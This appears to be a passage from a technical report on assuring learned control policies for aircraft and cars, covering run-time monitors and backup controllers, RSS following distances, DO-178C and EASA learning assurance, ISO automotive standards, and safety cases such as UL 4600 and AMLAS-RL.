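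The difficulty is finding $R$. Engineers can work backwards from the unsafe states, as in the proofs for small networks, but this soon becomes impractical for a realistic aircraft model. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead simulate the backup from the aircraft's current state $x$ and calculate

$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big)\Big\}.$$

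Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the aircraft's state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, $T$ is the length of the simulation, and $h$ is the margin to the safety limit. The function $h_b$ is at least zero in a small set of states, such as level flight, where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. If $h_I(x)$ is at least zero, the backup keeps the aircraft within the safety limit throughout the simulation and ends in one of those states.

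For example, if an aircraft is sinking at 50 m/s and its pull-up slows the descent by 10 m/s every second, it loses 125 metres of height before it levels off. If it starts the pull-up 150 metres above the lowest permitted height, it levels off 25 metres above that limit. If it starts at 120 metres, it drops 5 metres below the limit.

### Switching and filtering

Switching to the backup can be abrupt. Suppose a car's policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the backup would brake at 4 m/s², and braking at 1 m/s² would be just enough to keep the car in a recoverable state. Switching to the backup would make the car brake at 4 m/s², whereas a filter, which changes the policy's action only as much as safety requires, would make it brake at 1 m/s².

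Many filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $u_\pi$ is the policy's action, $u$ is the action that the filter sends on, and $h$ is now the margin to the edge of the recoverable set, known as a control barrier function. Its rate of change is $\dot h$, and the constant $\alpha$ limits how fast the margin may shrink. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by up to 10 m/s, and one of 2 metres by only 1 m/s. The car can approach the edge but never cross it.

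This calculation is too heavy for a detailed aircraft model when the margin itself comes from simulating the backup. Singletary and colleagues therefore blend the two commands:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_\pi+\lambda\,u_b,$$

where $u_b$ is the backup's command and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. In the braking example, $\lambda=0.4$ gives 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 m/s², the same as the optimising filter.

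The filter was tested on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and the permitted area, and the filter held every limit. If the scenarios were a random sample, 14 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, at 95% confidence, so most of the assurance has to come from the mathematical guarantee. That guarantee covers any command, which makes the pilot a fair substitute for a learned policy, but it requires an accurate model of the aircraft.

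Filters have disadvantages too. If the policy turns left around an obstacle and the backup turns right, an equal blend of the two steers straight at the obstacle, so the filter has to give the backup full control in time. Miller and colleagues add that control barrier functions are hard to construct when the unsafe regions are not known in advance, which is normal on a road. A switch is also easier to check, since engineers can test the backup alone and know that the vehicle will fly or drive exactly as it did in those tests.

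### The Boeing and Collins flight test

In 2021 a Cessna 208 Caravan flew near Moses Lake, Washington, with a collision avoidance network and a monitor. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work, and Boeing supplied the network. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary trained it by reinforcement learning in about a million simulated encounters (*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, 2023). The network chose turns and speed changes to avoid one other aircraft and then return to the original route. In training, the other aircraft always flew a fixed course.

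The network produced a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, which the existing autopilot then followed. This made monitoring easier, because the monitor could check the whole route before the aircraft flew any of it. When a policy moves the controls directly, a monitor can check only the next movement.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the monitor, which Collins Aerospace built. A second aircraft played the intruder and broadcast its position. When the system raised an alert, the network and a backup planner each produced an avoidance plan. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, assessed whether the two aircraft would stay well clear of each other, and selected a plan. According to Osipychev and colleagues, the monitor also requests a new plan or switches to the backup if the aircraft drifts too far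 from the predicted route during the manoeuvre.

Without a monitor, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route in 98% of over 10,000 simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network needs a safety layer. But in most of the failures, the intruder started so close that a safety layer probably could not have prevented a conflict. Preventing those conflicts would require an earlier alert.

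The network itself can also fail. Collins and Boeing researchers used a verification program and found that a Boeing network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance. Cofer also demonstrates the monitor with a deliberately defective network and with a moving storm cell to avoid.

Cofer says in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that run-time assurance guaranteed the absence of unintended behaviour in the flight demonstration. The 2023 slides do not report how often the monitor intervened. The guarantee depends on the intruder flying roughly as the monitor predicts.

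### A following distance for cars

For driving, the best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. The rules cover following, cutting in, right of way and blocked views. In traffic that moves in one direction, the smallest safe distance to the car ahead is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right]_+,$$

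where

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, which is the automated one,
- $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front,
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time,
- $a$ is the most it could accelerate during that time,
- $b$ is the least it will then brake,
- $B$ is the hardest the front car could brake, and
- $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 miles per hour), with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b$ = 4 m/s² and $B$ = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating when the front car brakes. It covers 10.25 metres during its response time, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore

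$$10.25+55.1-25\approx 40\text{ metres}.$$

As long as the gap is at least this large, braking still works as a backup. Once the gap becomes smaller, the car has to brake, whatever the policy proposes. The published argument also shows that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules. Since other drivers won't all do so, the practical aim is for the automated car never to cause a collision.

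The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car could reliably brake at 8 m/s² too, it would need a gap of only 13 metres. If rain halved the braking of both cars, to 2 and 4 m/s², it would need about 70 metres. A monitor set for a dry road therefore offers little protection on a wet one. If the monitor were always set for a wet road, the car would leave a gap of three and a half seconds, and other drivers would keep moving into it and making the car brake.

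### Can the monitor see what the policy missed?

The formula assumes that the car has detected the vehicle ahead and measured its speed correctly. If the sensors measure the speed of the car ahead as 22 m/s when it is really 20 m/s, the calculated gap falls to 35 metres. In the worst case above, the rear car would then hit the stopped car at about 6.5 m/s. If the sensors miss the car ahead altogether, a monitor that uses the same data cannot react to it.

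Errors shared by the policy and the monitor matter even when they are a small part of the total. Suppose that the policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an accident happens once in 10 million hours. But if 2% of the policy's mistakes come from a sensor fault that also makes the monitor miss them, an accident happens about once in 480,000 hours, or 21 times as often. The small-drone experiment with degraded satellite navigation also suggests that shared errors matter, since correcting the policy's position data helped and constraining its actions did not.

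The usual response is to give the monitor its own sensors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing aircraft whose neural network finds the centreline in camera images. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the line, one from satellite navigation, one from inertial sensors and one from a conventional image-processing program, and the system uses whichever estimate is most reliable at the time. When a network trained only on morning images ran in the afternoon, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

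A taxiway is an easy case because a monitor can look up its position in a database, whereas a car's monitor has to sense a child who is about to cross the road. It could use lidar or radar to detect that something is in the way, which needs less learning than recognising what the object is. But predicting where a pedestrian or cyclist will go needs much of the perception that made the policy hard to trust. Waymo calls its own checking layer "AI-based", so it is not the plain, hand-written monitor of the Simplex design.

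Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, expect that they can for flight, since predicting whether an aircraft will stay safe for a short time should be far simpler than navigating to a destination. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, are more doubtful. Their main example is a car's automatic emergency braking. They accept that a trusted backup channel can take the learned part off the safety-critical path, but think this works only for a rather small class of systems with limited autonomy.

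### Needless interventions

A cautious monitor can make a vehicle useless. If it checks for danger once a second and raises a false alarm in one check in a million, it will intervene needlessly about once every 278 hours. If the policy needs help once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 36 needless interventions for every useful one. Pilots had a similar problem with unnecessary alerts from TCAS II.

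Auto GCAS avoids most of this trouble by waiting until after a human pilot would have acted. It can wait because engineers know precisely how an F-16 pulls up and where the ground is. A monitor that must predict other people's movements needs a wider margin.

Lazarus and colleagues treat when to switch to the backup as a decision problem. In their example, the backup for a six-rotor drone cuts the thrust and opens a parachute, which ends the flight. The penalty is 1 for leaving the permitted area and $\alpha$ for opening the parachute. If the parachute always works and waiting brings no new information, the drone should open it when the probability of leaving the area exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, this rule allows up to 99 needless parachute landings for each escape prevented. They trained the monitor with reinforcement learning and restricted it to a weighted sum of a few measurements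 so that engineers could still verify it. It consistently performed better than a hand-designed monitor.

Miller and colleagues explain that even a monitor that knows exactly which states the backup can recover from intervenes too often, because the untrusted controller might escape from a situation that the backup could not. They used reinforcement learning to choose when to switch, and in most of their simulated scenarios the untrusted controller remained active for significantly more of the time. However, a learned monitor needs assurance of its own.

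It also helps to start with a gentler response than a full stop. Cofer's taxiing aircraft slows down first, which shortens its stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates. Sometimes this resolves the uncertainty within a few seconds, so the aircraft doesn't have to stop on a runway.

### Stopping, landing and flying on

A car's simplest fallback is to stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must end in a condition it can hold, such as level flight above the terrain. Even that is safe only until fuel runs low or other traffic approaches. Escaping one danger can also lead to another, as when pulling up from a hillside takes the aircraft towards another one overhead. Nagarajan and colleagues cite NASA work on choosing between conflicting monitors according to the risk each is meant to prevent.

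On crewed aircraft, the pilot can be the fallback, and ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function. A human fallback often fails in a car. Rueß and Burton note that emergency braking has to happen faster than a person can react, and a driverless taxi may have nobody on board.

Stopping a car is not always safe either. Suppose a human driver is following an automated car at 20 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 38 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 4 m/s², 13.5 metres is enough. A false alarm that triggers hard braking can therefore cause a collision, which is a strong argument for filters and graded responses. A car that has stopped in a fast lane, in a tunnel or in front of an ambulance also remains a hazard.

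Pulling over, the alternative to braking in the lane, requires the car to steer, find a gap and know what is around it. In 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging the woman underneath. A backup that can find a good place to stop needs much of the policy's ability, and it is least reliable when perception has failed. A sensible design therefore has the car pull over while it can still detect its surroundings reliably, and brake in its lane otherwise.

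## Controlling how the policy is developed

Run-time assurance reduces the amount of software that engineers have to trust, but they still need a reason to trust the rest. If a faulty monitor could destroy an aircraft, regulators expect such faults to be extremely improbable, and Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate that. Aviation engineers faced this problem long before neural networks, and they address it through development assurance. They follow a controlled process meant to prevent mistakes and leave a record that an outsider can audit.

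### Levels, traces and tests

The engineering standards organisation SAE International publishes ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems. The software counterpart is DO-178C, published by the American aviation standards body RTCA. Engineers first assess how badly each possible failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board. That severity sets the software's level, which determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer must meet.

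| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, with a much higher workload or some injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
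| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Regulators class a misleading TCAS II advisory as hazardous, so manufacturers develop that software to level B.

Suppose that a collision avoidance system must never order a descent close to the ground. Engineers turn this aim into a system requirement, such as "no descend advisory below 1,000 feet", and then into a line of code that suppresses descend advisories below that height. Someone checks that the requirement is right, which ARP4754 calls validation, and that the code meets it, which is verification. At each step the engineers record which requirement the new item came from, so an auditor can trace the path between the original aim and the line of code in either direction.

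At level A, three tests are enough for this line. They check that the system suppresses a descend advisory when the aircraft is low, keeps it when the aircraft is high, and keeps a climb advisory when the aircraft is low. Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that the advisory's direction and the aircraft's altitude both affect the result.

These measurements also help find unintended functions. If the tests cover every requirement but some code still has not run, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there. The developer has to resolve this before approval. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls a requirement precise enough for this work an actionable specification. Stating exactly what a system should do also lets an engineer work out what it should not do.

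### Where the chain breaks

None of this works in the same way for a trained network. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and engineers cannot trace a particular weight to a requirement or identify the weights that serve no requirement.

Code coverage can still be measured, but it is no longer very informative. A network's code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the same rule to every unit. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. That test tries only one of the $2^{300}$ possible combinations of active and inactive units in an ACAS Xu network.

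A more fundamental problem is that the requirements for a learned function can be hard to specify. For a network that recognises birds, Goodloe asks what a specification of a hummingbird would be, other than a large collection of pictures. The FAA's machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, states that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

Goodloe regards collision avoidance as one of the easier cases, because engineers already know how to build such a system conventionally and can therefore write actionable specifications for it. This is a fair point, although one requirement in the Reluplex study turned out to be badly chosen. A car's developer can use the same approach to write a usable rule about following distance, but it offers little help in specifying what a pedestrian is.

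### How ACAS X got through

ACAS X got through this process because its makers divided the problem. In 2018, RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published a joint standard for ACAS Xa that contains the algorithm, as pseudocode, and the optimised table. Every manufacturer implements the same policy and can use the standard's test encounters to compare its equipment's output with the expected output.

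The manufacturer writes ordinary software that reads a table, interpolates between entries, adds some costs and chooses the lowest total. Engineers can trace each of these steps to the published algorithm. Even the rule about descending near the ground stays visible, because the system adds that cost in flight. By comparing files, the manufacturer can find any entry in the installed table that differs from the standard.

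DO-178C therefore assures that the equipment on the aircraft contains the policy in the standard, but it provides no evidence that the policy is good. That evidence came from the encounter models, the flight tests and the working groups that decided which shortfalls they could accept. In ARP4754's terms, simulation validated the requirements, and the traditional process began once the table became a requirement.

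Carmakers have nothing like this shared table. Each trains its own policy, on its own data and for its own arrangement of cameras and other sensors, and treats the result as a trade secret. ACAS Xa's main table takes five numbers as input, which any suitably equipped airliner can supply. Airlines also need a common standard so that their aircraft's systems can coordinate and two aircraft don't both climb to avoid each other. Cars today mostly avoid each other without such coordination.

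When manufacturers share a policy, they can also share the work of testing it. For example, EUROCONTROL's 140 million simulation runs apply to every manufacturer's ACAS Xa. But a flaw in a shared policy can affect the whole fleet, as TCAS's failure to reverse some advisories did.

### EASA's learning assurance

For policies that cannot be approved as a table, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing learning assurance to replace the development steps that do not work for them. It still aims to find and correct errors in development, but it checks the data and the training as well as the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the process as W-shaped because it adds a second V, for the learning, to the usual V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests.

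Developers first define the operational design domain, which for an ACAS Xu network would include the permitted ranges of distance, angle and speed. They then have to show that their data cover this domain, with correct labels and no important gaps. They keep separate data sets for training, tuning and the final test, and record how they produced each version of the network so that an investigator can trace a fault in the finished model back to a batch of data or a training run.

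The deployed network may also differ from the trained one, because engineers often compress it or convert it to run on aircraft hardware. EASA expects them to show that these changes did not degrade its behaviour.

The hardest objective concerns generalisation, which is how well the network performs on inputs it did not see in training. EASA asks for a numerical bound, and one way to get it is to test the network on fresh data. By the $3/p$ rule, if the network makes no errors on 300,000 independent test inputs, its error rate is below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

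The other way is to derive a bound from the training data and the complexity of the network. In its crudest form,

$$\text{true error}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training examples, $N$ is the number of different networks that training could have produced, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. An ACAS Xu network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each gives an $\ln N$ of about 290,000. To get the last term down to one percentage point, the developer would need about 1.4 billion examples. The same network's original table had 120 million states. Sharper bounds exist, but a developer who needs a small number will usually get further with a large test set.

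Both bounds also assume that inputs in service have the same distribution as the data. A policy in a closed loop affects its own inputs, so this assumption can hold on recorded data and fail as soon as the policy starts to steer. Learning assurance is therefore better suited to a network that recognises runways than to one that controls the flight path.

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list similar evidence. They do not specify how much would be sufficient for a given level of criticality, which is what an applicant most needs to know.

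### Rules that stop short of reinforcement learning

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. It deals with systems that assist people or work alongside them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which the program looks for patterns without answers. Reinforcement learning is to follow.

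EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. As of September, it had not yet published that proposal or responded to the comments on the first, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

EASA has developed its technical guidance faster than its rules. In June 2026 it released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The draft also covers "advanced automation", where a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. Such guidance helps applicants prepare, but it is not yet a settled way to get approval.

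A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, formed in 2019, has been writing an industry standard that both EASA and the FAA could accept, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still unresolved. The standard was still a draft in early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* gives target dates of 31 December 2026 for publication and 30 June 2027 for a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard.

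The first edition will apply only to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and only up to level C. A network that replaced TCAS II would be level B and therefore out of scope, regardless of how it was trained.

Reinforcement learning can take place before deployment, as it did in simulation for Boeing's collision avoidance network and Waymo's driver. Goodloe describes it as learning during deployment, which would be a reason for caution because the policy might keep changing in flight. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones and will approve learned systems first.

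Even when the policy is frozen, reinforcement learning is harder to audit than supervised learning. In supervised learning, an auditor can compare the network's answer on a test example with the correct one. In reinforcement learning there is usually no correct answer, only a reward that arrives later and depends on everything the policy did in between. The policy also generates its own training data by acting in the simulator, so there is no finished data set to check for gaps before training begins. The reward and the simulator serve as the requirements, and an error in either can train the policy to do something no one intended.

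A developer might try to avoid the exclusion by training a policy with reinforcement learning and then training a second network to imitate it. The second network would learn through supervised learning, with the first policy providing a target answer for every example. Waymo already makes its onboard model in roughly this way, to reduce its size. But the target answers are only as good as the first policy, so the auditor would have to ask for evidence that the first policy is safe.

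### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. It agrees with each applicant on what evidence will be sufficient and records the agreement in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, which used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaced an algorithm that required too much computation.

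Collins submitted descriptions of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA accepted this as a means of compliance and did not relax the usual standards even though the network was a small part of a larger system. However, those standards are light at level D. DO-178C does not require structural coverage at that level, or a trace from each line of source code to a detailed requirement, so Collins did not have to solve the two problems that make networks hard to certify at higher levels. The precedent therefore helps applicants with other advisory functions but does little for those who want a network to command a climb.

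### Attempts to certify a neural ACAS Xu

Researchers have tried to work out what a certifiable ACAS Xu network would look like. The system's lookup table is a great advantage because it gives an answer for every grid state. This makes it a complete, if enormous, specification, and training a network to match it counts as supervised learning.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposed a hybrid system that uses the networks where a verifier can prove that the advisory is one the table would allow, and extracts from the original table elsewhere. This saves less memory than using the networks alone, but it gives auditors a claim they can check and makes the evidence behind the table relevant to the networks as well.

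*Toward the Certification of Safety-Related Systems Using ML Techniques* (Gabreau et al., 2022) used the same system, ACAS Xu, as its worked example. It drew on the ideas then under discussion for ED-324 and presented template arguments that link each objective to evidence from the network's development. Both efforts were research exercises, and neither led to a certified product.

Another option is to restrict the operational design domain to conditions the proofs cover. This could exclude most uncrewed aircraft, since Bak and Tran's proof holds only at speeds that few of them reach.

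### Three standards for cars

The car industry has a similar tradition, although its standards have less legal force. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while countries that apply UN vehicle rules require approval from an authority first.

The oldest of the three main standards, ISO 26262, first appeared in 2011 and deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the braking software. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, for a situation that almost nobody could control). In the standard's table, ratings that add up to 10 give the strictest level, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

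Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, with a severity of 3 and an exposure of 4. If an attentive driver could nearly always brake in time, controllability is 1 and the total of 8 gives level B. With nobody at the wheel, controllability rises to 3 and the total of 10 gives level D. The developer faces much the same demands for traceable requirements and code coverage as in aviation, and a trained network is similarly hard to reconcile with them.

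A learned policy can also be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned. When Zoox's robotaxi misjudged the car creeping out of a driveway, every component may have been working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of the design or from foreseeable misuse. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and then test for hazards they have not yet identified, as the creeping car was before Zoox's crash.

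The standard does not fix how small the unknown part must be. Developers set their own acceptance criteria and have to justify them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of the other two to machine learning. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, manage data sets as carefully as code, analyse how errors in the component's output could cause harm, and monitor the component in service. They must then combine the evidence in an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues when a field needs guidance but is not yet ready for a full standard.

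The three documents set out the work a developer should do on a learned planner, and ISO/PAS 8800 comes close to EASA's learning assurance. But two companies could follow all of them and produce cars with very different crash rates.

### Does a good process make a safe product?

The standard objection to this approach is that an impeccable process can still produce a dangerous product. The Boeing 737 MAX is a painful example. Two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false data from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were flawed, as was the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

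Defenders of development assurance do not claim that it measures a failure rate. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby have shown how it can support a very low one all the same. Suppose that a careful process makes engineers 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault at all, and testing suggests that, if there is one, it causes a failure at most once in 100,000 hours. The average failure rate they should expect is then at most

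$$0.01\times 10^{-5}=10^{-7}\text{ per hour},$$

or one failure in 10 million hours, a hundred times better than the tests alone could show. The argument depends on the 99%, which is a judgement, but it explains why process is worth something even to people who care only about results.

It works much less well for a learned policy. A short, hand-written monitor might be free of dangerous faults, but hardly anyone would say that of a network that disagrees with its own table in 2% of states, or of a car's planner that its makers expect to keep correcting. If the chance that the policy has no dangerous fault is close to zero, the first factor is close to 1 and the process barely improves on the test result.

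Development controls can still reveal some problems that tests miss. A review of the training data could show in an afternoon that it contains no wheelchair users at night, while a fleet might drive a million miles before encountering one. Such reviews are therefore worth requiring, but they do not provide an estimate of how many gaps remain.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a similar concern that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA has told the industry that it expects requirements and evidence for six properties of the model itself: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

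This correction is sensible for a network that recommends a cruising altitude. But all six properties concern single outputs or the data behind them, so the developer of a policy could demonstrate all six and still miss collisions like those Bak and Tran found, which build up over a series of advisories.

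## Arguing the whole case with a safety case

A developer can have good simulation results, a million miles without a serious crash, a proof about the monitor and complete development records, and still not know whether this evidence shows that the car is safe. The simulations may leave out the fog in which the monitor fails, and the million miles may come from an older version of the software. Advocates of safety cases conclude that no single kind of evidence is sufficient. The developer has to write down why the evidence together supports the claim that the system is safe, so that others can check the reasoning.

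*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) gives the view of a developer, the driverless truck company Aurora. Beuse and Lieu write that "evidence without a claim is simply trivia". Safety cases are much older than driverless cars. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people, and nuclear power, railways and air traffic control use them too.

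EUROCONTROL's recommendation to accept ACAS Xa shows why it helps to write the reasoning down. Two working groups had accepted some missing advisories in exchange for fewer alerts. In a safety case, that judgement would be a separate step in the argument with its own reasons, and a critic could challenge it without disputing the simulation results.

Carmakers used to argue for safety mostly by collecting the documents that their standards require. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) finds that this was adequate for driver assistance but not for automated driving, and recommends building the safety argument alongside the design.

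### A small case for a learned planner

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim.

Suppose that a developer claims that its car will have at most one injury crash per million miles through bad planning, on one city's streets, in dry weather and at up to 40 miles per hour. The car has a learned planner and a monitor that can brake. With made-up numbers, the developer might divide the claim like this:

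| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner proposes a dangerous path at most 20 times per million miles | Closed-loop simulation |
| Danger arises as often in the simulated traffic as in the city | Comparison with supervised driving there |
| The monitor stops at least 95% of the dangerous paths | Tests that feed dangerous paths to the monitor |
| The car runs the same software that the engineers tested | Development records and a comparison of files |

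If there are 20 dangerous paths per million miles and the monitor misses 5% of them, it misses one per million miles. The developer cautiously assumes that each missed path causes an injury.

A reviewer then notices that the engineers gave the monitor the correct position of every object in its tests. In the car, the monitor gets those positions from the same perception system as the planner. If one dangerous path in ten occurs because perception missed an object, the monitor can't stop those two, and it misses 5% of the other 18. The rate becomes

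$$2+18\times 0.05=2.9\text{ per million miles},$$

almost three times the claimed limit. All the test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim. Engineers call such a doubt a *defeater*, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes as something that can undo a claim.

The developer now has to resolve the doubt or make a weaker claim. It could give the monitor its own radar. If the radar detects 90% of the objects that perception missed, the rate falls to about 1.2 per million miles, which is still slightly too high. The developer would then need a better radar, a better planner or a narrower operational design domain.

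In a real safety case, engineers often draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. Here, the assumption symbol would have shown from the start that the argument depends on the monitor having the correct position of every object.

### UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, including cars. Beuse and Lieu describe it as the first standard to cover the whole of safety assurance for automated vehicles, from design to deployment. It lists subjects that a safety case must address, and an assessor checks how thoroughly the developer has addressed them. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. The lists help developers find and rebut doubts they might otherwise miss, but the assessor's check for thoroughness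 does not measure how safe the car is.

Aurora based its own framework partly on UL 4600 but had to extend it, because the standard doesn't cover testing prototypes with a human supervisor on board, which Aurora was doing at the time. Aurora therefore keeps a large set of claims and selects those that apply to each operation. With a supervisor in the truck, the case includes claims about how Aurora hires, trains and monitors supervisors. For driverless operation, Aurora replaces those claims with others, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe state after a fault.

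A developer that removes the human supervisor can't reuse the supervised system's safety case unchanged, because any step that relied on a human to notice a mistake needs new evidence.

### AMLAS, from York

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle, while AMLAS, a method from the University of York, produces the part of the safety case that concerns a machine learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates AMLAS on a network that recognises road signs.

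The method has six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Translate those requirements into terms that suit machine learning. For example, "stop at stop signs" might become "recognise a stop sign from at least 60 metres away".
3. Specify and check the data for training and testing.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in training.
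5. Verify the model on inputs that it did not see in training.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements as part of the complete system.

For each stage, AMLAS provides an argument pattern, a template in which engineers fill in the details of the system and attach the evidence from that stage. If the network fails verification on night images, for instance, they may have to go back and collect more of them.

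The first stage matters because the same error can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. A network might correctly read a sign meant for traffic leaving a motorway but place it over the main carriageway. The car could then stop in fast traffic, a danger that a single accuracy figure would not reveal.

Engineers often reuse arguments from earlier safety cases. Paterson and colleagues warn that inappropriate reuse can be dangerous, and they use explicit patterns to reduce that risk. AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole system as given, so another part of the safety case has to show that those requirements are right.

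### What AMLAS-RL adds

The York team designed AMLAS for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

One change is that the requirements apply to whole sequences of actions, because engineers usually can't judge the policy's actions one by one. The requirements are therefore largely the same as those for the complete vehicle.

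Another change is that engineers in the third stage write three plans instead of collecting a fixed data set. One covers training, one covers the developers' own tests, and one covers verification by a separate team. The developers can't see the verification plan while they work, which prevents them from tuning the policy to pass verification.

The simulator has to meet the standards that AMLAS sets for data. Its physics should be accurate, its situations should cover the operating environment, and its sensor readings should resemble the real vehicle's. The training plan should also make the policy explore enough different states.

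Engineers have to record the reward function, but Imrie and colleagues advise against using a high reward as evidence of safety. For example, a delivery vehicle might earn a high reward by driving everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load. For the same reason, the failure log has to include the actions that led to each failure.

The case study used a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle, and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The developers trained it for 500 episodes and then tested it. The verification team ran its own random tests, added tests that started close to the obstacle, and built a simplified probabilistic model from another 5,000 runs.

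| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
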